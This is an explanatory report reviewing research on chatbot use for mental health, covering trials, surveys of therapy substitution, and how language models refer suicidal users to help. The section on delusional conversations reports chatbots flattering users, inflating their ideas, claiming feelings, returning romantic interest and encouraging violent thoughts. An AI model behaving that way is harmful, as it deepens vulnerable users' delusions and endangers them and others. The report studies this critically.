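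The ChatGPT result is also less certain than it looks. The researchers had not registered a prediction about ChatGPT against the control group, and they did not correct this comparison for having tested four outcomes. The probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance was 0.02. A simple correction multiplies that by four, to 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

At least 55 of the 147 participants (37%) did not complete the final questionnaire. Those who began with a more favourable attitude towards AI were more likely to complete it. Participants also knew which group they were in, so some in the chatbot groups may have reported feeling better because they expected to. Kuta worked for the company that owns ChatMind and helped develop the app, though outside researchers analysed the data. Any resulting bias would favour ChatMind over ChatGPT, but neither chatbot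 did significantly better than the other.

The pattern resembles results for purpose-built chatbots such as Therabot. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* combined earlier trials and found that the chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations compared with control groups but had almost no effect on anxiety.

### Why an assignment differs from a choice

Unlike most spontaneous users, the ChatGPT group in Kuta's trial followed a schedule. They talked to ChatGPT three times a week, received two reminder emails a week, and had to confirm that they had done their sessions. Only about six in ten completed all nine sessions. A spontaneous user may open ChatGPT only after a quarrel, talk for four hours instead of ten minutes, or come back every night for a year. The trial's schedule may have made participants reflect regularly on their problems, and it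 gave them little opportunity to develop heavy use.

Participants also differed from many spontaneous users in that they were not seeking treatment and were willing to be randomly assigned to use a chatbot or not. Many spontaneous users are more distressed, and some are already in therapy. A chatbot might help spontaneous users more because they have more to gain, or less because ten minutes of conversation can't do much for a severe illness.

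Whether a chatbot helps also depends on what the user would otherwise have done. The control group received no intervention, which is a fair comparison for someone who would have had no help. But if the woman with the quarrel would otherwise have phoned her sister, ChatGPT should be compared with that phone call, because it could be better than no help and still leave her worse off than the call would have.

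### Other trials and studies over time

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger trial, in which 2,302 people in the United Kingdom talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Even among those with the most serious problems, 62% said they had.

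Receiving advice temporarily lowered people's well-being, but by the follow-up they were doing no better or worse than the group that had talked about hobbies. About 95% of participants returned, so dropout is unlikely to explain the result. Because both groups talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show whether both kinds of conversation helped equally or neither helped. It also tested only a single conversation in the general population, so it might have missed a benefit that builds up over several conversations or appears only in distressed people.

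The two trials' results are compatible. If the ChatGPT group in Kuta's trial improved because they had regular attention or a reason to reflect, a comparison between two kinds of chat would hide that benefit. A review of earlier trials, *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, found a larger effect on anxiety against passive control groups (0.28 standard deviations) than against active ones, which received some alternative (0.18). However, the difference was not statistically significant.

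In another small trial, *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues, 2025) divided 60 Afghan women under severe strain among ordinary GPT-4, GPT-4 instructed to listen supportively, and a waiting list. Anxiety and depression fell more among women whose language more closely matched the chatbot's. This might mean that a chatbot helps more when it adapts to the user, or that women who were already recovering wrote in a way that was easier to match. If the groups were equal in size, each had only 20 women, too few to reliably detect anything but a large effect.

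Repeated use can change people's opinion of a chatbot even when its design stays the same. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a language model on five consecutive days. Some versions knew personal details about the user or remembered earlier sessions. Changes in how useful and how close the AI seemed depended more on repeated exposure than on this personalisation. When a long-term user calls ChatGPT useful, that opinion may partly reflect familiarity.

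Surveys can cover far more people than trials, but they have trouble separating cause from effect. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, people who used AI daily had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression than others, but the survey can't show which came first. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being, through less contact with people. That finding may not apply to someone who asks ChatGPT for advice once a month.

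### Chat logs from delusional conversations

Moore and colleagues analysed the chat logs of 19 harmed users, who are at the opposite extreme from the satisfied majority. These users came to the study through a survey, a support group and referrals from journalists. A language model labelled the messages with 28 codes, such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient", and its labels matched those of the majority of human raters in 78% of the cases people checked.

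The logs show how a delusion can grow during a conversation. A user would suggest an idea, and the chatbot would restate it, expand on it, and tell the user that they were unique and that the idea had grand implications. Chatbots attributed this kind of significance to the user or the idea in 37.5% of their messages. Nine of the 19 logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. In all but one of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed or implied that it had feelings. One person started using a chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a character.

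Affection and delusion often occurred together. When users expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became much more likely to express it in return and to imply that it was sentient. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after romantic messages as after others. Romantic replies may have kept people talking, but people already absorbed in a conversation are also more likely to say romantic things and to keep talking.

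Users expressed violent thoughts about other people in 82 messages. The chatbot encouraged these thoughts in a third of cases and discouraged violence in only about a sixth. One passage in the paper gives 17% for encouragement, apparently a mix-up of the two figures.

The paper reports sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80% in another. Its definition includes summarising what the user has said, which good therapists also do, and 36.3% of chatbot messages did this. More importantly, the researchers had no logs from unharmed users for comparison. If chatbots are just as sycophantic with everyone, sycophancy alone can't explain why these 19 people became deluded, though it might still be dangerous for people who are already vulnerable.

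The study can't show how common such spirals are, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that these experiences may be rare. They recruited people because they had come to harm and left out logs with no sign of delusion, so delusions appear in every log. Calculating a rate would also require the total number of users and the number who had similar experiences, and the 19 logs provide neither. Moore and colleagues also cite a review of psychiatric case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. That review doesn't provide a rate for chatbot users either, because it covers only people who were already seeing a psychiatrist and whose chatbot use came up in their notes.

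## Whether chatbot users see professionals less or more

Most chatbot users who have ever seen a mental health professional say they go about as often as they did before using chatbots. Among those who report a change, twice as many say they go less often as say they go more often. Much of that difference could come from therapy that ended for ordinary reasons. In the most detailed survey on the subject, chatbot users were more likely than other people to be in mental health care.

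### Five patterns of use

People can use chatbots in place of professional care or alongside it, but they can also use them before or after it. A conversation with ChatGPT can lead someone to make an appointment they would otherwise have put off. Someone who has asked for treatment can use a chatbot for support while they wait. Some people also start using one after treatment has ended, perhaps to practise what they learned or to get through a bad week.

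Suppose researchers had a woman's appointment records and knew when she first talked to ChatGPT about her mental health. The table shows what they would find under each pattern. Substitution has two rows because a chatbot can replace visits she was already making or visits she was about to start.

| Pattern | Her appointments after she starts using ChatGPT | Her appointments if she had never used it |
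|---|---|---|
| Substitution, already in care | Fall or stop | Would have continued |
| Substitution, not in care | None | Would have begun |
| Supplement | Continue as before | The same |
| First step towards care | Begin | Would have begun later or never |
| Bridge while waiting | Begin when her turn comes | The same |
| Use after care has ended | None | The same |

Records would provide only the middle column of the table, where different patterns can look the same. A former patient who talks to ChatGPT twice a week and has no appointments may be coping well, or she may be putting off a needed return to therapy. If her appointments begin in March, ChatGPT may have persuaded her to go, or she may have reached the top of a waiting list.

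The dates of a user's referral and last therapy appointment would help show whether ChatGPT was a first step toward professional care, a bridge until it began, or a replacement for it. If her doctor referred her before her first conversation with ChatGPT, the chatbot can't have prompted the referral and was more likely a bridge. If her last appointment was a year before that conversation, she didn't leave her therapist for a chatbot. The main surveys didn't collect either date. For instance, KFF's finding that 42% of users later followed up with a professional doesn't show how many had already booked an appointment.

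A Verasight poll asked users whether they would have someone else to talk to without a chatbot. It recorded only one answer per person, so someone with both close friends and a therapist had to leave one out. Having a therapist to talk to also doesn't mean that a person would have called them.

A comparison with people who don't use chatbots would be more informative. If 30% of users and 30% of similar non-users cut back on therapy over a year, chatbots probably caused few of the cuts. Even then, chatbots could be leading some people to see a therapist less and an equal number to see one more.

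### Who used chatbots in Ueda's survey

Ueda and colleagues surveyed 1,805 American adults aged 18 to 49 in October 2025. They recruited from an opt-in panel with an invitation that mentioned seeking help for mental health but did not mention AI, so it had no special appeal for AI enthusiasts. But the sample contained many people with experience of care. At the time of the survey, 22% were seeing a professional, 48% had done so only in the past, and 30% never had.

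In a typical week, 638 respondents (35%) used AI on at least one day to discuss or deal with mental health concerns. Two-thirds of them did so on one or two days a week, and nearly three-quarters used it for half an hour or less on those days.

The team classed 99 people (5.5% of the sample) as heavy users. These people used AI for mental health every day for any length of time, five or six days a week for at least 30 minutes a day, or three or four days a week for at least an hour a day. Of the 99, 53 reported daily use, so the group could include someone who spends five minutes a day with ChatGPT. The paper's description of heavy users as people who regularly spend hours in such conversations is therefore too strong.

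After adjustment for other differences, Black respondents had 2.09 times the odds of white respondents of using AI this way, and Hispanic respondents had 1.40 times the odds. Use was also higher among people in their thirties than among younger adults (odds ratio 1.42), and among people with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety than among everyone else (1.71). People outside the labour force, including students and people out of work, had half the odds of those in it. The paper's text reports no consistent pattern by employment, but its results clearly show this difference.

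In this sample, respondents with no close friend to confide in were no more likely to use AI than those who had one (odds ratio 0.80, confidence interval 0.59 to 1.07).

Use was more common among people who had seen a professional. From the counts in Ueda and colleagues' paper, 43% of people currently seeing a professional used AI for mental health weekly, as did 39% of those who had seen one only in the past and 24% of those who never had. Distress explains only part of this difference. When Ueda and colleagues adjusted for current symptoms, suicidal thoughts and demographics, current patients still had 2.14 times the odds of using AI this way compared with people who had never seen a professional, and former patients had 1.91 times the odds.

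That makes this result more informative than RAND's similar one, which did not take distress into account. But the adjustment is incomplete. The symptom questions cover only the past two weeks, and the researchers used a single cutoff, so a person with a long history of depression who felt well during those two weeks would count as not distressed. People who go to therapy may also be more willing to talk about their feelings with anyone, including a chatbot.

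### Are users more likely to have left therapy?

Of the 511 weekly chatbot users in Ueda's survey who had ever seen a professional, 172 (34%) were still seeing one, compared with 226 (30%) of the 756 other respondents who had ever seen one. If chatbots were drawing large numbers of patients out of therapy, the share should be lower among chatbot users.

The four-point gap is small enough to be due to chance. It also doesn't prove that chatbots have no effect on therapy use, because users were more distressed, and without chatbots an even larger share of them might have stayed in therapy. But the adjusted results are similar, with nearly the same odds of chatbot use for current and former patients. If chatbots were causing many people to leave therapy, these figures would be hard to explain unless chatbots were also leading about as many people to start it.

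### What users think of professionals

Ueda and colleagues also measured attitudes. They randomly assigned each respondent to imagine having either a mental health concern or suicidal thoughts, then asked them to rate help from a professional and help from AI on seven-point scales for nine pairs of adjectives, such as "useless" and "useful". For a mental health concern, professionals scored 1.72 points higher than AI, a large gap (1.2 standard deviations).

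Users rated AI much more favourably than non-users did, but the two groups rated professionals about equally. This matters for the substitution view because it suggests that people don't generally turn to chatbots because they think poorly of therapists. A person can think well of therapy and still use ChatGPT because it is cheaper or available late at night.

Heavy users did not show the general preference for people over AI. For a mental health concern, they gave AI an average rating of 5.56 and professionals 5.29, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 56 heavy users answered this version of the question. They may have come to value AI through long use, or they may have used it heavily because they already valued it.

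The survey also asked everyone to choose up to three sources of support they usually turn to. About 60% chose family, about 60% chose friends, 19% chose general AI tools and 6% chose mental health chatbots. The paper says that nearly 60% would turn "first" to family and to friends, but the two shares total more than 100%, so they must include second and third choices.

At least 184 of the 638 weekly users (29%) didn't put AI among their three usual sources. That minimum assumes that everyone who chose either kind of AI was a weekly user and that nobody chose both. For those who left AI out, a chatbot seems to supplement the people they rely on rather than replace them.

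### Reported changes in visits

The team asked the 511 weekly users who had ever seen a professional whether they had seen one more often, less often or about as often since they began using AI for the same purpose.

| Group | People | Less often | About the same | More often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All who were asked | 511 | 28.4% | 57.3% | 14.3% |
| Seeing a professional now | 172 | 15.7% | 58.7% | 25.6% |
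| Saw one only in the past | 339 | 34.8% | 56.6% | 8.6% |
| Heavy AI users | 83 | 50.6% | 37.3% | 12.0% |
| Other AI users | 428 | 24.1% | 61.2% | 14.7% |

The 28.4% is a share of respondents who had seen a human mental health professional and also used AI, because the researchers put this question only to that group. The 145 people who reported fewer visits are 11% of the 1,267 respondents who had ever seen a professional and 8% of the whole sample. The figure is easy to misquote because Ueda's summary for Syracuse University gives it as a share of "those who had ever seen a human mental health professional", and the paper's abstract uses similar words.

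Ueda's summary suggests that some users "may be using AI to replace, rather than supplement, human counseling". The paper gives a more cautious interpretation, describing the answers as perceived changes and leaving open whether AI caused them.

#### Why the split can mislead

The researchers grouped people by whether they were in counselling at the time of the survey, which partly depends on whether their visits had changed. Someone who stopped therapy after starting to use ChatGPT was counted among people whose counselling had ended, while someone who started therapy and was still going was counted among those in counselling. This could help explain why people in counselling more often reported an increase in visits than a decrease, which appears to favour the supplement view, and why the results for people whose counselling had ended appear to favour the substitution view.

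An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 100 people are in therapy when they start using ChatGPT for their mental health. Over the next year, 60 stop therapy because they recover, move or lose their insurance, and the other 40 continue as before. Another 15 ChatGPT users start therapy for unrelated reasons. A further 110 had stopped therapy before they first used ChatGPT, so their visits stay at zero.

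At the end of the year in this example, 55 people are in therapy, and 15 of them (27%) go more often than before. Another 170 are former patients, and 60 of them (35%) go less often than before. These percentages are close to the 25.6% and 34.8% that Ueda and colleagues found, even though ChatGPT changed nobody's visits in the example.

The 34.8% may therefore reflect little more than the end of treatment. The question didn't ask people why they had stopped, and most courses of therapy are meant to end. For the same reason, the 25.6% is weak evidence that chatbots lead people to therapy. Among people in counselling, increases outnumbered decreases only modestly (44 to 27). If the two were equally likely, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 20.

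It is puzzling that 29 (8.6%) of the people no longer in counselling said they had gone more often since they began using AI. They could have started and finished a course of therapy in that time, but some may have misread the question. It asked them to compare the periods before and after they began using AI, and people who took up ChatGPT gradually might not remember when they started.

The 27 people who were still in counselling but went less often are better evidence that ChatGPT is replacing counselling than those who had left, who may have finished treatment. They might be using ChatGPT to manage with monthly appointments instead of weekly ones. But therapists also space out sessions as patients improve, and some patients cut back to save money.

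#### Heavy users and distressed users

Half of the heavy users reported fewer visits, about twice the share of other users. With 83 heavy users, the true figure could be anywhere from about 40% to 61%, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. This is the survey's strongest sign that chatbots are replacing visits to professionals. It fits accounts of people who found that long conversations with a chatbot could take the place of therapy, and of people who could no longer afford their therapist and then spent hours with ChatGPT because they had nothing else.

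Users with moderate to severe symptoms were no more likely than others to report fewer visits to professionals (26% against 30%), which is mildly reassuring. Users with no close friend to confide in were more likely to report fewer visits than those who had one (36% against 27%), but only 66 users had no such friend, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

For comparison, the survey could have asked the 756 people who had seen a professional but didn't use AI weekly whether they went less often than a year before. If 28% of them had also said yes, the result for AI users would look unremarkable.

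#### People the question missed

The question about visits could not identify people who never sought care because they had a chatbot. Of the 638 weekly users, 127 (20%) had never seen a professional, so the researchers didn't ask them whether their visits had changed. Some of them might have booked a first appointment if ChatGPT hadn't made them feel better. Others might never have considered therapy and be getting some support for the first time, or might be about to make an appointment because ChatGPT suggested it.

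The survey could also miss substitution among former patients. Someone who finished therapy in 2022, became depressed again in 2025 and talked to ChatGPT instead of going back would have had no visits shortly before or after turning to it, and could truthfully answer "about the same". The 28.4% could therefore understate substitution among some users and overstate it among others.

### Young adults with more distress but no more care

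A survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24 found that chatbot users were more distressed than others but no more likely to seek professional help. Jon-Patrick Allem of Rutgers University led the study, *Generative AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Support* (Russell, Allem and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, late 2026). Khusainov (2026), a Russian physician, summarises it in *Треть молодых людей обращались к чат-ботам за психологической поддержкой* ("A third of young people have turned to chatbots for psychological support").

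In the survey, 34% of respondents had ever used a chatbot for advice or support with mental health difficulties, and 27% had in the past month. Past-month users were more likely than other respondents to have marked symptoms of depression and anxiety. They were also more likely to discuss their problems with friends and family, but no more likely to turn to psychologists, psychotherapists or psychiatrists.

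The result for friends and family is evidence against the fear that young people who confide in chatbots stop confiding in anyone else. Chatbots could still replace some of those conversations, since a distressed person has more to talk about and might have called friends even more often without a chatbot.

The result for professionals is more worrying than it may sound, because distressed people usually seek more care. Suppose half of recent users and 30% of other respondents had marked symptoms, and 40% of people with such symptoms and 10% of those without saw a professional. We would then expect 25% of recent users and 19% of the others to be seeing one. If the survey found 19% in both groups, recent users would have been getting less care than others with similar symptoms.

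Either the access view or the substitution view could explain such a shortfall. Allem points to embarrassment, the cost of treatment and the difficulty of getting an appointment, which would keep people away from professionals whether or not they had a chatbot. Chance could also contribute. A survey with about 405 recent users would fail to detect a real six-point gap roughly three times in ten, so "not more likely" doesn't mean the two groups were equal.

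In Ueda's sample, by contrast, 27% of weekly AI users were seeing a professional, compared with 19% of everyone else. McBain and colleagues also found more chatbot use among young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health. Age may explain some of the difference from Ueda's sample, since many people aged 18 to 24 have only recently become responsible for finding and paying for their own care. It explains the difference from McBain's sample less well, because those participants were even younger. But a family doctor is often easier to reach than a therapist, so distressed teenagers could see their doctor more often without getting any therapy.

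### Warnings and the intention to seek help

Companies could try to make chatbots a first step toward professional help by telling users when to seek it. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), researchers at Chinese institutions, tested two short messages of this kind in *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*. They asked 768 college students to imagine that their university had introduced a chatbot for questions about stress, sleep, study pressure and where to find help.

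The researchers randomly divided the students into four groups of 192. One group read only the basic description. Another also read that the chatbot would collect little personal information and protect what it collected. A third read a warning that it could not replace diagnosis, psychotherapy, crisis care or medical treatment, and that users should contact professionals or emergency services if their distress was severe or urgent. The last group read both messages. All the students then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

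| Message | Intention to seek professional help | Risk of relying on the chatbot too much | Willingness to use it as extra support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.34 | 3.10 | 3.28 |
| Privacy only | 3.39 | 3.03 | 3.66 |
| Warning only | 3.77 | 2.66 | 3.48 |
| Both | 3.96 | 2.42 | 4.00 |

The warning raised students' intention to seek professional help by an average of half a point, or about 0.7 standard deviations. The privacy message alone had almost no effect on that intention, and it had a small effect when combined with the warning. Neither message made students less willing to use the chatbot. Those who read both messages were the most willing to use it and the most willing to see a professional, so in principle a company could encourage users to see a professional as well without losing them.

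The effect of the warning is probably exaggerated, because the questions nearly repeated it. Students read that they should contact a professional if distress became severe, and soon afterwards they rated their willingness to do so. Some of their answers may show only that they had read the warning. They were also imagining a university's chatbot, and most were not in severe distress at the time. Someone who has talked to ChatGPT every night for months may take little notice of a warning.

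Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that intentions don't perfectly predict behaviour, and their experiment didn't measure what anyone did. The warning's effect on visits could be much smaller than its effect on intentions. Suppose that without the warning, 50 of 100 severely distressed students would intend to see a counsellor, and with it, 65 would. If half of those who intend to go do so, the extra 15 students make seven or eight more visits. If the warning creates weaker intentions, and only a fifth of the extra 15 act on them, there are three more visits.

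Obstacles to care, such as waiting lists and the price of appointments, would reduce the number further. A warning doesn't remove these obstacles, so it should work best for people who could see a professional but hadn't thought their problem serious enough. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers test the messages in a working chatbot and record whether people open links to services or take up referrals.

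### What therapists hear and what they miss

Therapists can help patients use chatbots as a supplement only if they know the patients are using them, and patients often don't tell them. Among the Belgian users Bernaerts and colleagues surveyed, most of those in treatment had not told their therapist. In RAND's second survey, 63% of young American users had told nobody.

These figures are compatible with the American Psychological Association's survey, in which more than three-quarters of psychologists said that patients talked about AI in therapy, because a single patient is enough for a psychologist to say yes. For example, if seven of a psychologist's 25 patients use chatbots for their mental health, and each has a one-in-five chance of mentioning it, the psychologist has a 79% chance of hearing about it from at least one.

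Therapists interviewed for *Psychotherapists' Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy* said clients had used tools such as ChatGPT to write journals, do therapy homework, practise conversations and organise their thoughts. Many therapists saw this as a complement to their work that could make clients more open or confident. One asked, "If GPT definitely helps you with journal homework, why not?"

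Another therapist in that study described a client who had argued with his roommate and asked ChatGPT what to do, and it suggested that he apologise. Because the client brought this to therapy, the therapist could discuss it with him. The advice might have been right, or he might have been someone who always apologises to avoid conflict, which ChatGPT could not detect from one account of the argument.

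However, therapists' impressions are likely to be too favourable, because they hear only from clients who stayed in therapy and felt comfortable mentioning the chatbot. A client who spends hours a night with it may be too embarrassed to say so.

#### How silence could affect treatment

Therapists decide what to try next partly by how the patient responded to the last thing they tried. A patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder might agree to stop asking her husband whether she locked the door, but then ask ChatGPT several times each evening instead. If her therapist hears only that she has stopped asking her husband and is no less anxious, the therapist might conclude that the exercise failed, when she is still seeking reassurance and hasn't yet done it.

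Silence about chatbot use could also mislead a clinician about the diagnosis. One of the interviewed therapists had clients who used AI to diagnose their own symptoms. A patient who has spent a week discussing bipolar disorder with ChatGPT may describe his moods in the terms he learned there and emphasise the episodes that fit. A psychiatrist who doesn't know this may take the neat description as strong evidence instead of asking him to start again with what happened on particular days.

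The therapeutic relationship could also suffer if a patient discusses the most painful subjects with a chatbot and brings only the rest to therapy. But a chatbot can also help someone first put into words something they later tell a therapist. And much of what patients leave out is harmless. Few people tell their therapist about every talk with a sister, and a patient who asked ChatGPT to reword an email to her boss has little reason to mention it.

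None of these effects has been measured well. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review of patients' chatbot use and its implications for psychiatry, finds good evidence that use is high and disclosure is low. It treats possible damage to diagnosis, treatment adherence and the therapeutic relationship as a hypothesis that researchers still have to test by following patients over time. The review also notes that a warm, affirming chatbot may help one patient open up but strengthen another's distorted beliefs, so a therapist would need to know what happens in the conversations as well as whether a patient is having them.

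McBain and colleagues recommend that clinicians raise the subject themselves. If they asked about chatbots as routinely as they ask about sleep or alcohol, patients wouldn't have to decide whether to admit using them. But clinicians need to know something about chatbots to make use of the answer. In *Practitioner Perspectives on the Uses of Generative AI Chatbots in Mental Health*, published in September 2025, most of the practitioners interviewed were unfamiliar with the use of chatbots in mental health care, and only one had used a chatbot for mental health support personally or with a client. One practitioner wanted to try different models before trusting them for clients. Many clients already use chatbots, so a patient who introduces a therapist to ChatGPT may have been using it for months.

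## People with suicidal thoughts and referral to human help

The four views differ most on suicidal thoughts, because a delay in getting help can be fatal. Suicide attempts peak between midnight and 3 a.m., according to research cited in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). At that hour, a chatbot may be all the person has to talk to. It may also comfort them enough that they don't tell anyone who could judge the danger or come and stay with them. A suicide prevention blogger, writing in *Chatbots and Suicide* (Speaking of Suicide, 2025), was both horrified and hopeful about how many people take these thoughts to chatbots.

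Real cases support both reactions. One American whom Ajmani's team surveyed called a chatbot a "life-saving bridge". This person was desperate and could reach nobody else, grew calmer during the conversation, and called their regular therapist in the morning.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. She had confided in ChatGPT for months but had not told her parents, best friend or therapist that she was suicidal. ChatGPT recommended the 988 lifeline, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people.

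The access view fits this case poorly, because Rottenberg already had a therapist. But nobody can know whether she would have told her therapist if ChatGPT had not existed. People hid suicidal thoughts long before chatbots. Speaking of Suicide (2025) points out that many fear that whoever they tell will call the police, who will take them to a psychiatric hospital against their will, and that some don't want anyone to stop them.

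### Who would tell a chatbot

Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, asked 58 people with clinically significant depression or anxiety where they would seek help for suicidal thoughts. The researchers added one question about chatbots and one about anonymous online sources to a standard questionnaire on informal help and formal services.

Participants were less willing to turn to a chatbot than to informal help or formal services. Willingness to use a chatbot was unrelated to willingness to use either of these, but it rose with willingness to use anonymous online sources. Chatbots and anonymous forums may appeal to the same people because neither requires them to face anyone they know.

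Heo and colleagues also looked at individual sources of help, after adjusting for how willing each person was to seek help in general. People who were more willing to tell a chatbot were less willing to tell friends but more willing to tell a partner. People with more severe anxiety were more willing to use a chatbot, but not other sources.

The comparison between sources is the firmest result. Each participant rated all of them, so differences between people matter less, and 58 people are enough to reveal a fairly large preference. The correlations are much less certain. With 58 people, a measured Pearson correlation of zero is compatible with a true value from about −0.26 to 0.26, so a result reported as "unrelated" could still be a modest link in either direction. Testing many sources also raises the chance of at least one false positive, to about 40% with ten independent tests. The results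 for friends and partners are therefore worth testing again but don't yet support the substitution view.

The study measured intentions, and the team selected people for depression or anxiety rather than for suicidal thoughts. In Ueda's larger survey, which measured reported use, suicidal thoughts were associated with heavy use (odds ratio 2.42) but not with whether people used chatbots at all.

### OpenAI's estimate

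OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The user figure is narrower because it excludes people who only hint at such thoughts or who have them without any plan or intent.

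OpenAI's staff defined the kinds of conversations they wanted to find, asked outside mental health experts to review the definitions, and used a detection system to search real conversations. The company called the result an initial analysis that might change significantly. It also warned that searching for something so rare means accepting some false alarms.

Even a low rate of false alarms can distort a figure as small as 0.15%. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million users really have these conversations and the system finds 900 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other users, it adds 999 false alarms, and the estimate is 0.19% instead of the true 0.10%. OpenAI's announcement gives no error rates, so readers can't tell whether false alarms make 0.15% too high or missed cases make it too low.

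Even a rate well below 0.15% would mean many people. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and 0.15% of 900 million is 1.35 million. If nine in ten of those were false alarms, 135,000 people would remain. The yearly number must be larger than that for any one week, unless exactly the same people have these conversations every week.

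OpenAI does not seem to have published a newer estimate. NPR still cited the 0.15% figure in August 2026, and the company has warned that its later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones.

The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT causes suicidal thoughts, because any group this large includes many people who have them. Ajmani and colleagues cite a figure of 12.8 million American adults who seriously considered suicide in 2023. If each had done so in only one week, about 250,000 adults, or roughly 0.1%, would have had such thoughts in an average week. Many people have them for much longer, so the real weekly share is higher. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI counts users worldwide and looks for signs of planning or intent, but OpenAI's figure of 0.15% is not so high that it needs a special explanation. It is also compatible with ChatGPT helping some of these people and harming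 others.

### How often models refer people to help

*Please Reach Out* (Benson, Bhatia and colleagues, November 2026) reports how eight language models respond when a user discloses distress. The team judged the responses by the guidelines for mental health first aid, which are meant for people without clinical training who want to help someone they know, rather than by the standards for therapists that researchers often use. Under these guidelines, first aiders should listen, encourage professional help when symptoms are severe, long-lasting or disabling, and not diagnose. At least 80% of a panel of practitioners and at least 80% of a panel of people with experience of the illness supported each guideline.

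The team wrote 840 short messages based on two questionnaires for depression and anxiety. The messages covered 42 symptoms at four levels, from absent (level 0) to severe (level 3), with five wordings for each. Another language model then recorded whether each reply referred the user to a mental health professional, another health professional or a helpline. It agreed closely with a team member trained in psychology (0.83 to 0.90 out of 1).

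All eight models referred users to human help far more often when a message disclosed a mild symptom than when it disclosed none. Some made more referrals as symptoms got worse, but others barely increased theirs. The models could also be too sensitive, since all eight made a referral when the user wrote only that their energy levels had not changed much.

For messages that implied suicidal thoughts, all the models nearly always referred the user somewhere, but not to the same place.

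| Model | Where it referred users who implied suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, GPT-OSS-20B, Mistral-7B | Always to both a helpline and a mental health professional |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Often to both |
| GPT-5-Mini | Always to a helpline, rarely to a mental health professional |
| OLMo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B | More often to a mental health professional than to a helpline |

This part of the test used only 15 messages for each model. A model that gave a helpline in all 15 replies could still have a true rate of giving one as low as about 82%. The messages were also indirect, using phrases such as wanting to "go away forever", so a model that left out a helpline may not have recognised the danger.

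Someone in acute distress may stop reading a chatbot's reply before reaching the helpline. Across all the messages, replies averaged 358 words, and the helpline usually came about two-thirds of the way through. When Gemma included a helpline, an average of 885 words came before it, which would take nearly four minutes to read. On average, the models also went against the guidelines in nearly a quarter of the replies the team checked by suggesting that the user might have a particular disorder.

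Most models made fewer than half as many referrals when the researchers told them to play a fantasy character. In such role-play, a model can't easily distinguish a user's real despair from part of the story. Telling models not to help also reduced referrals in nearly every case, although the guidelines advise first aiders to gently offer resources even to people who seem not to want them.

Most of the models were small and free for anyone to download, and none was among the strongest available in November 2026. Benson and colleagues tested GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 through the companies' programming interfaces, so the results leave out any crisis message that an app adds. The results also don't show how often ChatGPT's users see a referral. The researchers warn that more referrals are not always better, because a supportive reply doesn't always need one.

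### When a referral helps and when it feels like dismissal

A referral is most likely to help when the person hasn't thought of the service, could use it at that moment, and is ready to do so. If any of these conditions isn't met, giving them a phone number may not help. Rottenberg had a therapist and had received the 988 number. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that people who intend to die need to be connected to someone trained to assess the risk and get them into care.

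Ajmani and colleagues collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis, recruiting them through the website and newsletter of the non-profit Mental Health America in May and June 2025. They also interviewed 16 clinicians and advocates. After the conversation, 22% of the users tried a coping exercise the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. Another 16% went to sleep, which may still have got them safely through the night.

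None of the 53 users reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One user grew frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", then went to bed without calling. Someone who has finally put their despair into words may take a standard helpline message as a sign that the conversation is over. More than half of the 53 had never tried a helpline, so many may also have doubted that it would help, or feared what would happen if they called.

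This doesn't show that referrals to helplines fail for suicidal people. The researchers defined a crisis broadly, and only four of the 53 turned to the chatbot while actively suicidal. Even if half of all suicidal users called when a chatbot suggested it, there would be a one in 16 chance that none of four did. The survey also doesn't show that chatbots led a fifth of users to professional care, because some might have sought it anyway. People with worse experiences may also have been less likely to read a mental health newsletter and answer its survey.

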